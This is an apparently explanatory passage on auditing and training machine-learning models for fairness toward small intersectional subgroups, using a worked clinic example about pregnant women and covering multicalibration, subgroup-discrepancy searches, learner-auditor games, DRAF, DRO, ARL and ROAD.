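Calibration for pregnant women as a whole may still not be enough. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 pregnant women have high blood pressure, and 900 of them need an urgent appointment, compared with 100 of the rest. A score of 50% for every pregnant woman is then 40 points too low for those with high blood pressure. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that giving every member of a group the group's average score can discriminate while remaining calibrated. Multicalibration rules this out if the family of groups includes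 combinations of pregnancy and blood pressure.

Whether the 50/52/2 model passes multicalibration depends on its scores. If half of the pregnant women are ill and the model gives each of them a 2% chance, it fails by 48 percentage points. But suppose the clinic accepts everyone who scores above 50%, and pregnant women have a 49% chance of illness. A model that gives them all 49% is perfectly calibrated for them, yet the clinic refuses all of them. Multicalibration checks the scores but not the cut-off, so the clinic would also need to check its decisions.

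Multicalibration doesn't require equal error rates either. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this with an example about weather forecasts. A forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance, and it rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The forecasts matched how often it rained in each city, but the dry days in the first city had been given an 80% chance of rain, compared with 20% for the dry days in the second. This difference would count as unfair under a criterion like equalized odds.

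Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer can make any model multicalibrated without reducing its accuracy, as measured by average squared error. But their guarantee covers only subgroups above a minimum size. In their simplest bound, halving that size multiplies the data required by 64, although they also prove better bounds.

### The largest discrepancy

A more recent measure, from *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025), compares each subgroup's share of the people a model accepts with its share of the people the model refuses, and takes the largest difference. In the city, pregnant women are 0.08% of the accepted and 3.92% of the refused, a difference of 3.84 percentage points.

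In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) prove that this discrepancy is subgroup fairness on another scale. It equals Kearns and colleagues' product divided by the accepted share times the refused share, here 0.0096/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.0384. The divisor is the same for every subgroup, so the same subgroup is worst under both measures. Both also give little weight to small groups.

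Pregnant women, women who are not pregnant, and everyone who is not pregnant tie for worst subgroup in the city, so a search could return any of them. A reader told only that the model accepts 52% of women who are not pregnant, against 50% of everyone, might reasonably dismiss the problem as trivial, so it is worth also checking the people outside the reported subgroup.

| Measure | Result for the 50/52/2 model | How to read it |
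|---|---|---|
| Subgroup fairness | 0.0096 | Passes at γ = 0.01 |
| Differential fairness | 3.26 | Far above 0.22, the equivalent of the four-fifths rule |
| Worst-case ratio | 0.038 | Far below 0.8 |
| Multicalibration | Depends on the scores | Fails by 48 points if pregnant women score 2% and half are ill |
| Maximum subgroup discrepancy | 0.038 | No agreed limit |

The two values of 0.038 match by coincidence. A perfectly fair model would have a worst-case ratio of 1 and a discrepancy of 0.

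### Real gaps and accidents

Even a small group can be large enough to judge. Suppose the model in the town accepts only one of the 20 pregnant women. If each had a 50% chance of acceptance, a result this low would occur about once in 50,000 tests, so 20 women are enough to establish such a large failure. But if the model accepts eight, chance is a reasonable explanation, since eight or fewer would be accepted in a quarter of tests.

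As with the age bands, the worst of many subgroups can look bad by chance. If a fair model accepts half of all patients and the clinic examines 1,000 subgroups of 20 people, about six subgroups will have four or fewer acceptances. A subgroup with just one acceptance would still stand out, because the chance of finding any such subgroup is about 2%.

An auditor can correct for having searched many subgroups. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) describes a method that finds the subgroup with the strongest evidence of bias, then repeats the search on versions of the data in which any bias is due to chance. The subgroup counts as significant only if its score is unusually high compared with the highest scores from those repeated searches. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) provides confidence bounds that hold for many subgroups at once. An adjustment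 makes the bounds useful for small groups but loosens them for the largest ones. Neither method can supply information that the data lacks, and *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) warns that results for extremely small subgroups remain uncertain.

Němeček and colleagues prove that the number of people needed to estimate their discrepancy grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, while for older ways of comparing two populations it can grow exponentially. The guarantee is loose for a group as small as pregnant women. With ten yes-or-no attributes, 50,000 accepted patients and 50,000 refused ones, the worst-case margin of error at 90% confidence is about 0.062, more than the entire discrepancy of 0.038. In their tests on US census data, the estimates stabilized with far fewer people than the full datasets contained. Němeček and colleagues also exclude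 subgroups with fewer than ten people in the sample.

### Auditing as a prediction problem

Calculating the gap for one subgroup is easy, but there are soon too many subgroups to check one by one. A subgroup's description can require each yes-or-no attribute to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so ten attributes produce 59,049 descriptions and twenty produce about 3.5 billion. Kearns and colleagues avoid listing them by turning the audit into a prediction problem. The auditor looks for a simple rule, based on the protected attributes, that predicts the model's decisions better than a guess based on the overall acceptance rate.

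In the city, the model accepts half of all patients, so someone who always guesses "accepted" is right 50% of the time. The rule "refused if pregnant, otherwise accepted" is right about 1,960 pregnant patients and 49,960 others, or 51.92% of the total. This small advantage comes directly from the unfairness. If pregnant women had the average acceptance rate, the rule would be right about half of all patients. Instead, 960 appointments are missing among pregnant women, which makes 960 more of the rule's predictions correct. The model gives those appointments to other patients, which makes another 960 correct. In general, for a model that accepts half of all patients:

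$$P(\text{best rule based on } g \text{ is right})\;=\;\tfrac12\;+\;2\,P(g)\,\bigl|P(\text{accept}\mid g)-\tfrac12\bigr|$$

The last part is twice the product that defines subgroup fairness. A rule based on a subgroup therefore predicts decisions better than chance exactly when that subgroup has a large product, so an algorithm that can find one can also find the other. Kearns and colleagues prove this with slightly looser constants, and prove a similar result for false positive rates by looking only at people without the outcome.

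If the model accepted 90% of patients, guessing "accepted" every time would be right 90% of the time and reveal nothing about any subgroup. Němeček and colleagues avoid this by giving the accepted and refused groups equal total weight. They compare their classifier to an adversary, which helps explain what debiasing misses. The adversary in debiasing predicts sex from the decision, whereas an auditing classifier like theirs predicts the decision from any combination of the attributes. An auditor given only sex would find nothing wrong in the city, but one also given pregnancy would find the rule above.

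The prediction problem is a form of weak agnostic learning. A class of rules is weakly agnostically learnable if some fast algorithm, with high probability, finds a rule with an error rate of at most ½ − ε′ whenever the class contains a rule with an error rate of at most ½ − ε. Here ε′ may be smaller than ε. The learning is "agnostic" because it doesn't assume that any rule fits the data well, and "weak" because the rule found only has to do slightly better than chance.

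Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can do this in a reasonable time on all possible data, even for rules as simple as "female, over 40 and disabled". The theorem of Kearns and colleagues means that auditing for subgroup fairness is equally hard in the worst case. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for multicalibration.

The equivalence applies to each dataset separately, so if an ordinary learning method can predict the decisions in a clinic's data, it can also audit them. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search subgroups defined by 18 protected attributes in a dataset on communities and crime. Anyone can confirm a subgroup found this way by calculating its acceptance rate. But if the search finds nothing, the model may still be unfair, because the method may have missed a subgroup.

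This seems to happen in practice. In a 2026 paper, Němeček and colleagues compared the regression method with their own method, which uses mixed-integer optimization to rule out large sets of subgroups without checking each one. On five sets of census data, their method consistently found subgroups with notably more unfairness than the regression method found, and it could do better even in five minutes. An audit with the older method might therefore pass a model that exceeds the limit.

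Exact searches are also faster than the theory might suggest. In the 2025 tests, the largest dataset had over five billion possible subgroups, and all but 13 runs found the provably worst one within ten minutes. The open toolkit *humancompatible.detect* (2025) offers this search and a test of a single named subgroup against a chosen tolerance.

### If pregnancy is not recorded

All these searches cover only the attributes an auditor receives. In the framework of Kearns and colleagues, the auditor sees the protected attributes, the decision and the true outcome. The auditor may not know that other features exist, such as consumer data that a credit company has bought. If the clinic's data has no pregnancy column, no search can return "pregnant women" as a subgroup.

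Other attributes may still provide a hint. Suppose the auditor has sex and age, and all 2,000 pregnant women are among the city's 15,000 women aged 20 to 40. The model accepts 2% of the pregnant women and 52% of the other women in this age group, so the acceptance rate for the whole group is 45.3%, which looks only slightly low.

Some measures weaken more than others. The product for subgroup fairness falls from 0.0096 to 0.0070. Differential fairness, which was by far the clearest warning when the data included pregnancy, falls from 3.26 to 0.14 and now satisfies the four-fifths rule. A measure that ignores group size helps only if the auditor can describe the small group accurately.

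An auditor can also search for subgroups defined by attributes that are not protected. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that the subgroups in multicalibration need not depend on sensitive attributes. If most pregnant patients have a prescription for prenatal vitamins, an auditor with access to prescriptions could use it to find almost the same group. The clinic would then need someone who recognises that the prescription suggests pregnancy.

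### Searching for the model's mistakes

Another approach is to look for groups with unusually high error rates. In the earlier example where the 50/52/2 model makes no mistakes about men, it makes 960 about pregnant women and 960 about other women. Its error rate is 1.9% overall but 48% for pregnant women, who suffer half of the mistakes despite being 2% of the patients. Even among all women aged 20 to 40, the error rate is 8.1%, more than four times the average, which is a much clearer sign of a problem than an acceptance rate of 45%.

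The sign is clear because the model is otherwise accurate. If it was wrong about 20% of everyone else, the error rate would be 23.7% in that age group and 20.6% overall, a difference that would be easier to overlook. Like equalized odds, the search depends on reliable records of who was ill.

*Multiaccuracy* (2018) gives an early version of this search, in which a second model is trained to predict the first model's errors from a person's features. Two standard methods, ridge regression and decision trees, were effective at finding groups on which the first model performed poorly. Multiaccuracy is a weaker condition than multicalibration because it requires a subgroup's scores to be right only on average, not at each score value.

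*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea on a large scale at Meta. Developers choose which features matter, but don't have to define any groups. The method trains decision trees on those features and the model's own score to find regions where the score is too high or too low and correct it there. Because a correction in one region can disturb another, the method repeats the process until performance on separate data stops improving.

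Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models. In live tests, it significantly outperformed a standard calibration method on 24 of 27 models. On more than 120 others, it improved a common measure of calibration for 86% of them and the logarithmic loss for 88.7%. These results are averages over all users, so they show that the method is practical and usually improves a model, but they don't show that it helps a subgroup that makes up 2% of users. MCGrad also uses average loss to decide when to stop, so it could stop before correcting an error that affects very few people.

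Other methods group similar cases and check where mistakes are most concentrated. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) uses one that requires no demographic data. It clusters people by how the algorithm treats them, then tests on separate data whether the differences between clusters are statistically significant. Separate data is important because a method that searches for bad clusters will always find some. But splitting the data leaves fewer people for each step. If the town's clinic set aside half its records, only about ten pregnant women would remain for the test.

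Researchers call a group with concentrated mistakes an error slice. *AIA²* (2026) finds slices in text data by combining each example's text with the model's prediction for it. The predictions capture the model's behaviour, and the text helps avoid grouping unrelated examples together. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) audits medical image classifiers using written reports and other patient information as well as the images. This could help find hidden subgroups, because a doctor's report may mention a pregnancy that no column in the dataset records.

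*CB-SLICE* (2026) describes slices using recognisable concepts and shows why even a known problem group may need dividing further. For example, models often get photographs of blond men wrong, and within that group, young men and men with rosy cheeks can form separate problem groups. In the paper's tests, the slices consisted mostly of examples from a single known problem group. This makes a slice easier to interpret but doesn't guarantee that the method found everyone affected.

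A person can also help with the search. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) studied models that detect toxic comments. Their method selects a few mistakes, focusing on the most uncertain cases, and an annotator judges whether they belong to the same slice. For several slices, it reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels. A clinic could similarly ask a nurse to read a sample of records from wrongly refused patients. If the nurse noticed that many were pregnant, the clinic could label more records and measure the gap directly.

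It is unclear how well these methods would find a group like this one. *GH-ESD* (Zhang et al., 2025) points out that existing tests mostly use image classification with simple misleading patterns, such as birds photographed against the wrong background. The researchers who build these tests already know which slices are there, but a clinic wouldn't know whether it had found the worst one. A slice may also have no claim to protection as a group, such as a set of blurred images or patients whose record numbers end in 7.

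When a model has been trained with an adversary, the auditor should search for subgroups in the original records or use a separate model to describe those records, as *AIA²* does with text. If training has removed pregnancy from the model's representation, clusters built from that representation can't separate pregnant women from similar patients. If the records contain no trace of pregnancy either, no search will find the group, and the clinic would have to ask its patients.

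## Can training protect subgroups that are named in advance?

If the clinic records pregnancy, the simplest repair is to have the adversary predict whether a patient is a man, a pregnant woman or a woman who is not pregnant, rather than just a man or a woman. The method of Zhang and colleagues allows this because it works with any protected variable, including one that combines several attributes.

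In the 50/52/2 example, access to the decision lowers this adversary's loss from 0.777 to 0.765 but does not lower the loss of an adversary that predicts only sex. Training then pushes the model to accept more pregnant women.

That pressure becomes weak long before the gap closes. If the model accepted 40% of pregnant women and 50% of everyone else, using the model's decision would lower the adversary's loss by only about 0.0004, because the loss is an average over all patients and 98% of them aren't pregnant. A developer could give pregnant patients more weight in the adversary's loss, but training would then depend on a small number of records.

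### How quickly the data run out

With more attributes, the number of combinations grows so fast that the records for each one soon become scarce. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* counts the combinations in four datasets:

| Dataset | Protected attributes | Possible combinations | Combinations present | Present, but with at most 1% of records | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
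| Dutch | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 60,420 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 3 | 24 | 24 | 3 | 3,365 |
| Adult | 4 | 16 | 16 | 2 | 48,842 |
| Communities and Crime | 18 | 262,144 | 1,180 | 1,175 | 1,994 |

The smallest combination in Adult has 192 people, so only about one in eight training batches of 32 records would include any of them. In Communities and Crime, the combinations that occur have fewer than two records on average. For this reason, Němeček and colleagues reject treating every combination as a new protected attribute.

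Methods that remove information from a finished representation face a similar limit. When Subramanian and colleagues tried to hide 80 overlapping subgroups in text at once, each pass deleted 80 dimensions of the representation, and performance collapsed after four passes. But scarce data can't be the only difficulty. When Chen and colleagues used adversarial debiasing for two attributes at once, there were only four combinations, yet the gap between them narrowed in little more than a third of scenarios.

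### A game between a learner and an auditor

Kearns and colleagues avoid training on every combination by repeatedly searching for the worst one. Their method alternates between two programs. The learner trains a classifier, and the auditor searches the protected attributes for the subgroup with the largest product of size and gap, the quantity that their definition of subgroup fairness limits to γ. If the product exceeds γ, the auditor adds a penalty for that subgroup and the learner trains again. As a single objective, this is:

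$$\min_{D}\;\max_{w}\;\;\text{error}(D)\;+\;\sum_{g}w_g\,\bigl(\text{size}_g\times\text{gap}_g(D)-\gamma\bigr),\qquad w_g\ge 0,\;\;\sum_g w_g\le C$$

D is a collection of classifiers, w_g is the weight of the penalty for subgroup g, and C caps the total weight. The auditor maximises the expression by putting all the weight on the worst subgroup, or no weight on any subgroup if all are within the limit. It therefore never has to list the other subgroups.

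Suppose the clinic starts with the 50/52/2 model and sets γ to 0.001 and C to 10, the value used in the experiments. Pregnant women have a product of 0.0096, so the auditor can return them as the worst subgroup. With the full weight on that subgroup, accepting one more pregnant woman lowers the objective as much as avoiding 9.8 wrong decisions would. Accepting anyone else raises it as much as 0.2 wrong decisions would, because it raises the average that pregnant women are compared with. The learner's next classifier therefore accepts every pregnant woman, ill or not, and accepts other patients only if their chance of illness is above 60%.

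This overcorrects, but the auditor next checks the average of the classifiers so far, and the first two accept 51% of pregnant women on average. The learner likewise responds to the average of the penalties so far, so the swings tend to shrink over the rounds.

The method produces a whole collection of classifiers rather than a single fair one, and the clinic picks one at random for each patient. A pregnant woman has a fair chance of an appointment before the draw, although some classifiers may refuse nearly all pregnant women and others may accept all of them. A refused patient might reasonably object that a healthier woman got an appointment only because she drew a different classifier.

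Kearns and colleagues prove that one version of the game comes close to the best possible result within a limited number of rounds, provided that both programs always find their best response. For 1,994 records, a tolerance of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the limit from the proof's formula is about 66 billion rounds. Their experiments therefore use fictitious play, the simpler version described above, which is only guaranteed to converge eventually.

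### The experiment with 18 attributes

Each record in Communities and Crime describes an American community, and the learner predicted whether it was among the 30% with the most violent crime. The auditor searched subgroups defined by 18 attributes, such as each racial group's share of residents and average income. It looked for differences in false positive rates, here the share of lower-crime communities that the model wrongly labeled high-crime.

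The most accurate model had an error rate of about 12% and an unfairness of 0.025. That could mean a gap of 25 percentage points for a subgroup whose lower-crime communities make up 10% of the data. The fairest model had an error rate of about 21%, and the auditor found no unfairness in it. Always predicting "lower crime" would be wrong 30% of the time, so this model still had some predictive value.

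Most of the improvement added relatively little error. In a follow-up study, Kearns and colleagues reduced unfairness on the same data from 0.026 to below 0.005, while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. Judging by the first experiment, removing the rest would raise the error rate by about another 5 percentage points.

The auditor used linear regression, which can miss unfair subgroups, so the follow-up also included a more thorough check. This check involved only two protected attributes, the shares of white and black residents, so the researchers could test a grid of 400 subgroups directly. The largest unfairness fell from 0.028 to below 0.0028 after 1,301 rounds. Training overcorrected in the early rounds, much as in the clinic example. At first the model wrongly labelled mostly white communities high-crime more often. By round 7 it made this error more often for mostly black communities,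 and by round 13 the pattern had reversed again.

These results come from the training data, so they don't show how fair the models would be on new records. The records also describe places rather than people. On a sample of 2,021 people from Adult, the game had not converged after about 180,000 rounds, but it still produced some useful compromises between accuracy and fairness. Constraining each attribute separately did almost as well as the game on the law students' records, but much worse on the other three datasets. Some developers may therefore not need the game, but they would have to audit the simpler model to find out.

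### One adversary for a whole list of groups

DRAF, the method in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, uses adversarial training, but only for groups with enough data. The developer lists every group defined by one attribute, every group defined by two, and every full combination of attributes that exceeds a minimum share of the records. The list includes the broad groups because a model can do well on the usual subgroup measure and still treat women as a whole unfairly.

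An obvious design would train a separate adversary for each group on the list. DRAF trains only one, together with a set of weights, v, that determines which groups it concentrates on. Let c_i list person i's memberships, with 1 for each group the person belongs to and −1 for each of the others, and let u_i = v·c_i be the weighted sum. If f_i is the model's prediction for that person and g is the adversary, the objective is equivalent to:

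$$\min_{f}\;\;\frac1n\sum_i \ell(y_i,f_i)\;+\;\lambda\,\max_{g,\,v}\;T\bigl(|R|\bigr),\qquad R=\frac{2\sum_i(u_i-\bar u)\,g(f_i)}{\sum_i(u_i-\bar u)^2}$$

The first term is the task loss. The second is λ times the strongest relationship the adversary can find between the predictions and any weighted mix of group memberships. T is an increasing function that keeps training stable.

If all the weight is on one group, R is the difference between the adversary's average output for that group and its average output for everyone else. The maximum R is therefore at least as large as the gap for any listed group, so training that reduces this maximum limits all the gaps at once. In the experiments, almost all the weight ended up on a single group, which makes the method similar to an auditor that returns the group with the largest gap.

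Suppose the clinic's list includes pregnant women and the adversary's output is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a refusal. In the 50/52/2 example, the average output is 0.02 for pregnant women and 0.51 for everyone else, so R is −0.49. Unlike the product of size and gap, R wouldn't shrink if the subgroup were smaller. But the subgroup's size determines whether it is on the list. With a minimum share of 1%, which the researchers chose for Adult, pregnant women would qualify because they are 2% of the patients, but they wouldn't if only 0.4% of women were pregnant.

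A theorem in the paper supports this rule by showing that the error in measuring the worst gap depends mainly on the size of the smallest listed group and hardly at all on the number of groups. A long list is therefore safe if every group on it is large enough. Going from 16 combinations to 16,384 also raised the running time by only 27%.

The experiments used the four datasets in the table above. On Adult and Dutch, a simple penalty on each attribute's gap worked about as well as DRAF. On the online comments, where the task was to detect toxic language, DRAF achieved better subgroup fairness than the simple penalty at the same accuracy. Its clearest advantage was on Communities and Crime, where it beat the simple penalty on both single attributes and subgroups. It also beat a version of the Kearns method there, but only on single attributes. This last comparison is hard to interpret because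 the researchers replaced the method's original game with a penalty on the worst full combination.

Protecting named subgroups can reduce accuracy. On Adult, a version of DRAF for equalized odds cut the largest gap in true positive rates, weighted by subgroup size, from 0.057 to 0.006. FairICP, another adversarial method, reached 0.015. But accuracy fell from 85.5% to 80.4% under both methods. About 76% of people in Adult have incomes below the threshold, so a model could be right that often by always predicting a low income. This drop therefore erased more than half of the ordinary model's advantage over that guess.

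Gaps shrank consistently for large subgroups and, with a suitable minimum share, for medium ones, but small subgroups did not reliably benefit. On average, their gaps stayed about the same or widened slightly, with wide variation. The researchers recommend concentrating on groups for which fairness in training carries over to new people. This is statistically sensible, but it leaves the smallest groups unprotected.

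DRAF has a practical advantage for a clinic with incomplete records. If a patient's pregnancy status is missing, training can still count the patient in groups defined only by sex or age and leave them out of the pregnancy comparison. In a test on the Adult dataset with 1% of one attribute's values missing, this gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy than the Kearns-style method, which discarded the incomplete records.

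### Adding firm limits as they are needed

Němeček and colleagues also search for the worst subgroup, but they replace the penalty with a firm limit, γ. A mixed-integer solver, which can find provably best solutions to problems that involve yes-or-no choices, looks for an accurate classifier. A separate search then looks for a subgroup whose unfairness exceeds γ. If it finds one, the solver adds a constraint for that subgroup and looks for a new classifier. This repeats until the search finds no more violations. The result is a single classifier, so patients' predictions don't depend on a random choice between classifiers.

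The method needs few constraints. One of the five sets of Californian census data in the experiments had 56 million possible subgroups, yet no run needed more than 47 constraints. Most subgroups never come close to the limit, and reducing unfairness to one often reduces it for others that overlap with it.

On the training data, the models kept almost exactly to the limit. On new data, violations were mostly less than 1.5 times the limit, and accuracy was only modestly lower than without a fairness constraint. In one of the five datasets, the Kearns method exceeded the limit even on the training data. However, the solver had up to four hours to train a simple linear model on data from 10,000 people, so the approach suits small models that people can inspect and not large neural networks.

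How much a firm limit protects a subgroup also depends on its value. The experiments used a γ of 0.01 for four datasets but 0.005 for the fifth, because a model trained without any fairness constraint already passed at 0.01. The clinic's 50/52/2 model would also pass at 0.01, so the solver would add no constraint for pregnant women.

Limits that ignore subgroup size can protect small groups better. Subramanian and colleagues trained a hate speech detector with limits on the gap in true positive rates for all 80 subgroups. The largest gap on new data fell from 34 points to 14, but the F1 score also fell by about 5 points. In their other task, telling nurses from surgeons, limits on each attribute alone worked at least as well.

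### Representations with removable parts

All these methods require the developer to choose the protected groups before training. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) try to postpone that choice in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*. Their representation has a separate part for each protected attribute and a remainder for everything else. A user who needs decisions that don't depend on sex deletes the part for sex, while one concerned about older women deletes the parts for both sex and age.

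Training rewards the model for reconstructing each record from its representation and for predicting each attribute from the corresponding part. It also penalises dependence between the parts. To measure that dependence, the training program shuffles the parts among different people and trains an adversary to distinguish the shuffled representations from the real ones. If the adversary can't tell them apart, the parts are independent, and deleting one leaves no trace of it in the others. The model needs the protected attributes only during training, whereas DRAF's predictor takes them as inputs for every decision.

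This flexibility would let the clinic keep the part for pregnancy when it chooses a drug and delete it when it shares the representation with someone who doesn't need to know. But sex and pregnancy can't be independent. If the program shuffled accurate parts for both, about 1% of the results would describe pregnant men, and the adversary would identify them as shuffled. Training would therefore somewhat favour blurring one of the two parts. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that research on such representations offers little guidance for correlated attributes.

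Their results were best on artificial images of simple shapes. The task was to predict a shape's horizontal position without relying on the type of shape, which was correlated with position. The method almost eliminated the gap between shapes with very little loss of accuracy, while earlier methods reduced the gap by at most about 0.05.

The method did less well on real data. On Communities and Crime, with three protected attributes, it was generally more accurate than competing methods at the same level of fairness, but not for every combination. On the CelebA photographs, it did well for many of the 12 pairs of attributes but found no fair solution for people who were neither overweight nor wearing glasses. The adversary scaled badly to these images, so the researchers replaced it with a statistical estimate. They concluded that no method they tested was robust across all subgroups in real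 data.

### Hiding a subgroup is different from serving it well

Naming pregnancy can make things worse if the adversary receives the whole representation. If the adversary predicts only sex, the representation can still group the town's 20 pregnant women with 20 men, which allows up to 50% confidence that a patient is pregnant. A model that chooses blood-pressure drugs can then give everyone in that group a safer drug. If the adversary instead predicts three categories (men, pregnant women and other women) and training removes all the information it could use, every patient appears to have the same 2% chance of pregnancy. The model can then no longer identify that group to give it the safer drug.

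Training would also discard information about pregnancy at a much lower λ. A column that shows who is pregnant carries about seven times as much information about the three categories as about sex, so the penalty for keeping it is about seven times as large. In the earlier example of urgent appointments, the break-even λ falls from 0.70 to 0.10.

Applying demographic parity to the final decision doesn't solve this problem. If the clinic must give the safer drug to men, pregnant women and other women at the same rate, it can protect all 20 pregnant women only by giving that drug to all 1,000 patients.

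When pregnant women need something different, the developer should instead compare how often the model meets each subgroup's needs. Limiting the share of ill patients it misses makes the model more likely to use information about pregnancy, because if it can't recognise pregnant women, it may be unable to tell which of them are ill. The learner and auditor can use such a limit, as can the mixed-integer method, but γ must suit the size of the subgroup. If ill pregnant women are 1% of the city's patients, keeping the gap in their miss rate within 5 percentage points requires a γ of 0.0005, far stricter than the 0.01 used in most of the census experiments.

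A limit on a gap also permits levelling down, since the model could meet the limit by missing more ill men and non-pregnant women instead of finding more ill pregnant women. The clinic could avoid this by setting a minimum standard, such as requiring the model to find at least 90% of ill pregnant patients, whatever it achieves for everyone else. For a single named group with enough records, this is simpler than any of the searches above. The standard would still be hard to check on new patients, since a town with 20 pregnant women may have only ten who are ill.

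All of this requires the data to include a pregnancy column. Without it, the auditor in the city might return the subgroup of women aged 20 to 40, whose acceptance rate is 45.3%. The learner could raise that rate to 50% by accepting 57.4% of the women in this subgroup who are not pregnant, while still accepting only 2% of those who are.

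## Can training protect subgroups that nobody has named?

Without a pregnancy column, the clinic can't identify pregnant women as a subgroup for an auditor or an adversary. But it can see which patients the model serves badly, and some training methods use that information to give certain records more weight. These methods don't require knowing what those patients have in common.

### Training for the worst-served patients

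Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all patients. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimises the loss under the worst of many possible reweightings of the data. In a simple version called CVaR-DRO, the developer picks a share α, and training minimises the average loss of the worst-served share α of the n patients:

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{S:\,|S|\ge\alpha n}\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\ell\bigl(f(x_i),y_i\bigr)$$

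Here S can be any set of patients that is large enough. Suppose the clinic has to choose between two models, and everyone within a subgroup has the same loss:

| Average loss | Pregnant women | Everyone else | All patients | Worst 2% | Worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.50 | 0.20 | 0.226 | 1.50 | 0.252 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.255 | 0.50 | 0.260 |

Ordinary training selects model A because pregnant women are only 2% of the patients. DRO with α set to 2% selects model B. It does this without any information about who is pregnant, because the worst-served 2% happen to be the pregnant women.

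The choice depends on α. If α is above 42%, the worst-served set includes so many other patients that DRO selects model A too. If α is as small as one patient in the city of 100,000, training concentrates on the patient with the highest loss, which may come from a typing error in the records. This is the old problem that the people a model gets wrong always form a subgroup with terrible results. DRO avoids this problem only by assuming a minimum size for the groups that matter.

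The assumption also determines what DRO can guarantee. A subgroup with a share of at least α cannot have a higher average loss than the worst-served fraction α of the data. The guarantee is much weaker for smaller subgroups. With α at 20%, a 2% subgroup could have an average loss ten times the figure that training minimises.

Hashimoto and colleagues applied DRO to fairness in 2018, as Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues explain in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020). Following Rawls, both teams aim to make the worst-off group's results as good as possible, rather than to close gaps between groups. Levelling down, such as making the model worse for men, therefore gains nothing because it doesn't improve the worst result.

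### An adversary that looks for errors

In adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), the method that Lahoti and colleagues proposed, the adversary doesn't try to guess anyone's sex. It receives each patient's features and true outcome, and gives high scores to the kinds of patient on whom the model has a high loss. The training program turns these scores, a, into weights, and the model h then minimises the weighted loss:

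$$\min_{h}\;\max_{a}\;\sum_i w_i\,\ell\bigl(h(x_i),y_i\bigr),\qquad w_i=1+\frac{n\,a(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j a(x_j,y_j)}$$

The 1 in the formula gives every record a weight of at least 1, so every record still counts. Suppose the adversary in the town of 1,000 gives the 20 pregnant women a score of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. The weights are then about 8.8 and 1.9, so pregnant women receive 8.8% of the total weight instead of the 2% they would receive with equal weights.

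The adversary can do this only if something in the records identifies the women, such as a prescription for prenatal vitamins. Gohar and Cheng describe this reliance on correlations as typical of methods that work without protected attributes. It is also meant to keep the adversary from singling out mislabelled records. If the errors are scattered at random, no simple rule describes them, so a simple adversary can't find them. On these small datasets, a linear adversary worked best.

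Lahoti and colleagues removed the protected attributes from three datasets and used those attributes only to measure the results. The table shows the AUC of the worst-off protected group.

| Training method | Adult | Law students | Compas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.867 | 0.790 | 0.674 |
| DRO, tuned for overall AUC | 0.869 | 0.683 | 0.616 |
| ARL | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.658 |

ARL helped a little on two datasets and did slightly worse than ordinary training on the third. Its largest gain was for the smallest protected group in Adult, whose AUC rose from 0.875 to 0.942. By contrast, a method designed to narrow gaps between groups lowered the AUC of Adult's worst-off group to 0.835.

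Lahoti and colleagues suggest that ARL did poorly on Compas because its labels are noisy and its features reveal less about the protected groups. A linear model could predict race from the other features and the outcome with 61% accuracy on Compas, compared with 90% on Adult. These accuracies are hard to compare because they depend on how large the majority is in each dataset. Some of the benefit on Adult may also have been unrelated to subgroups, because ARL gave extra weight to people with high incomes, who are a minority in the data, even when the model already classified them correctly.

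ARL is still a standard baseline, but newer methods have outperformed it in some tests. In *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (2026), a method that uses the correlation between protected and other attributes did better than ARL on a set of face photographs.

### An adversary for sex that concentrates on some regions

ARL and DRO try to reduce errors, whereas ROAD, the method of Grari and colleagues, tries to reduce gaps between protected groups inside regions of the data that nobody has specified. It keeps the usual adversary and adds a network that assigns a weight to each person. The weight is high where the adversary guesses sex easily, so training works hardest on hiding sex there:

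$$\min_{f}\;\max_{r}\;\frac1n\sum_i L_{\text{task},i}\;-\;\lambda\left[\frac1n\sum_i r_i\,L_{\text{adv},i}\;+\;\tau\,\frac1n\sum_i r_i\log r_i\right]$$

L_task,i is the predictor's loss for person i, L_adv,i is the adversary's loss for that person, and r_i is that person's weight. The adversary trains on everyone equally. The last term penalises uneven weights, and the temperature, τ, sets how strongly.

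The weights must average 1 among women and 1 among men. To see why, suppose 80% of the people in a dataset are white and the predictions contain no information about race. An adversary that gives everyone an 80% chance of being white has a loss of 0.22 for each white person and 1.61 for each other person. If the weights only had to average 1 overall, white people would get four times as much weight as others at a temperature of 1, only because their race is easier to guess. When Grari and colleagues tried weights that only averaged 1 overall on the law students' data, where one racial group is about four times as large as the other, most of the fairness effort fell on the larger group.

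For a given adversary, each person's best weight is proportional to exp(−L_adv,i/τ), rescaled to average 1 within the person's sex. Suppose the adversary's loss is 0.30 for 10% of women and 0.69, the loss from random guessing, for the rest. At a temperature τ of 1, the weights are 1.41 and 0.95. At 0.1, they are 8.5 and 0.17. At very high temperatures, everyone's weight is close to 1 and ROAD becomes ordinary adversarial debiasing.

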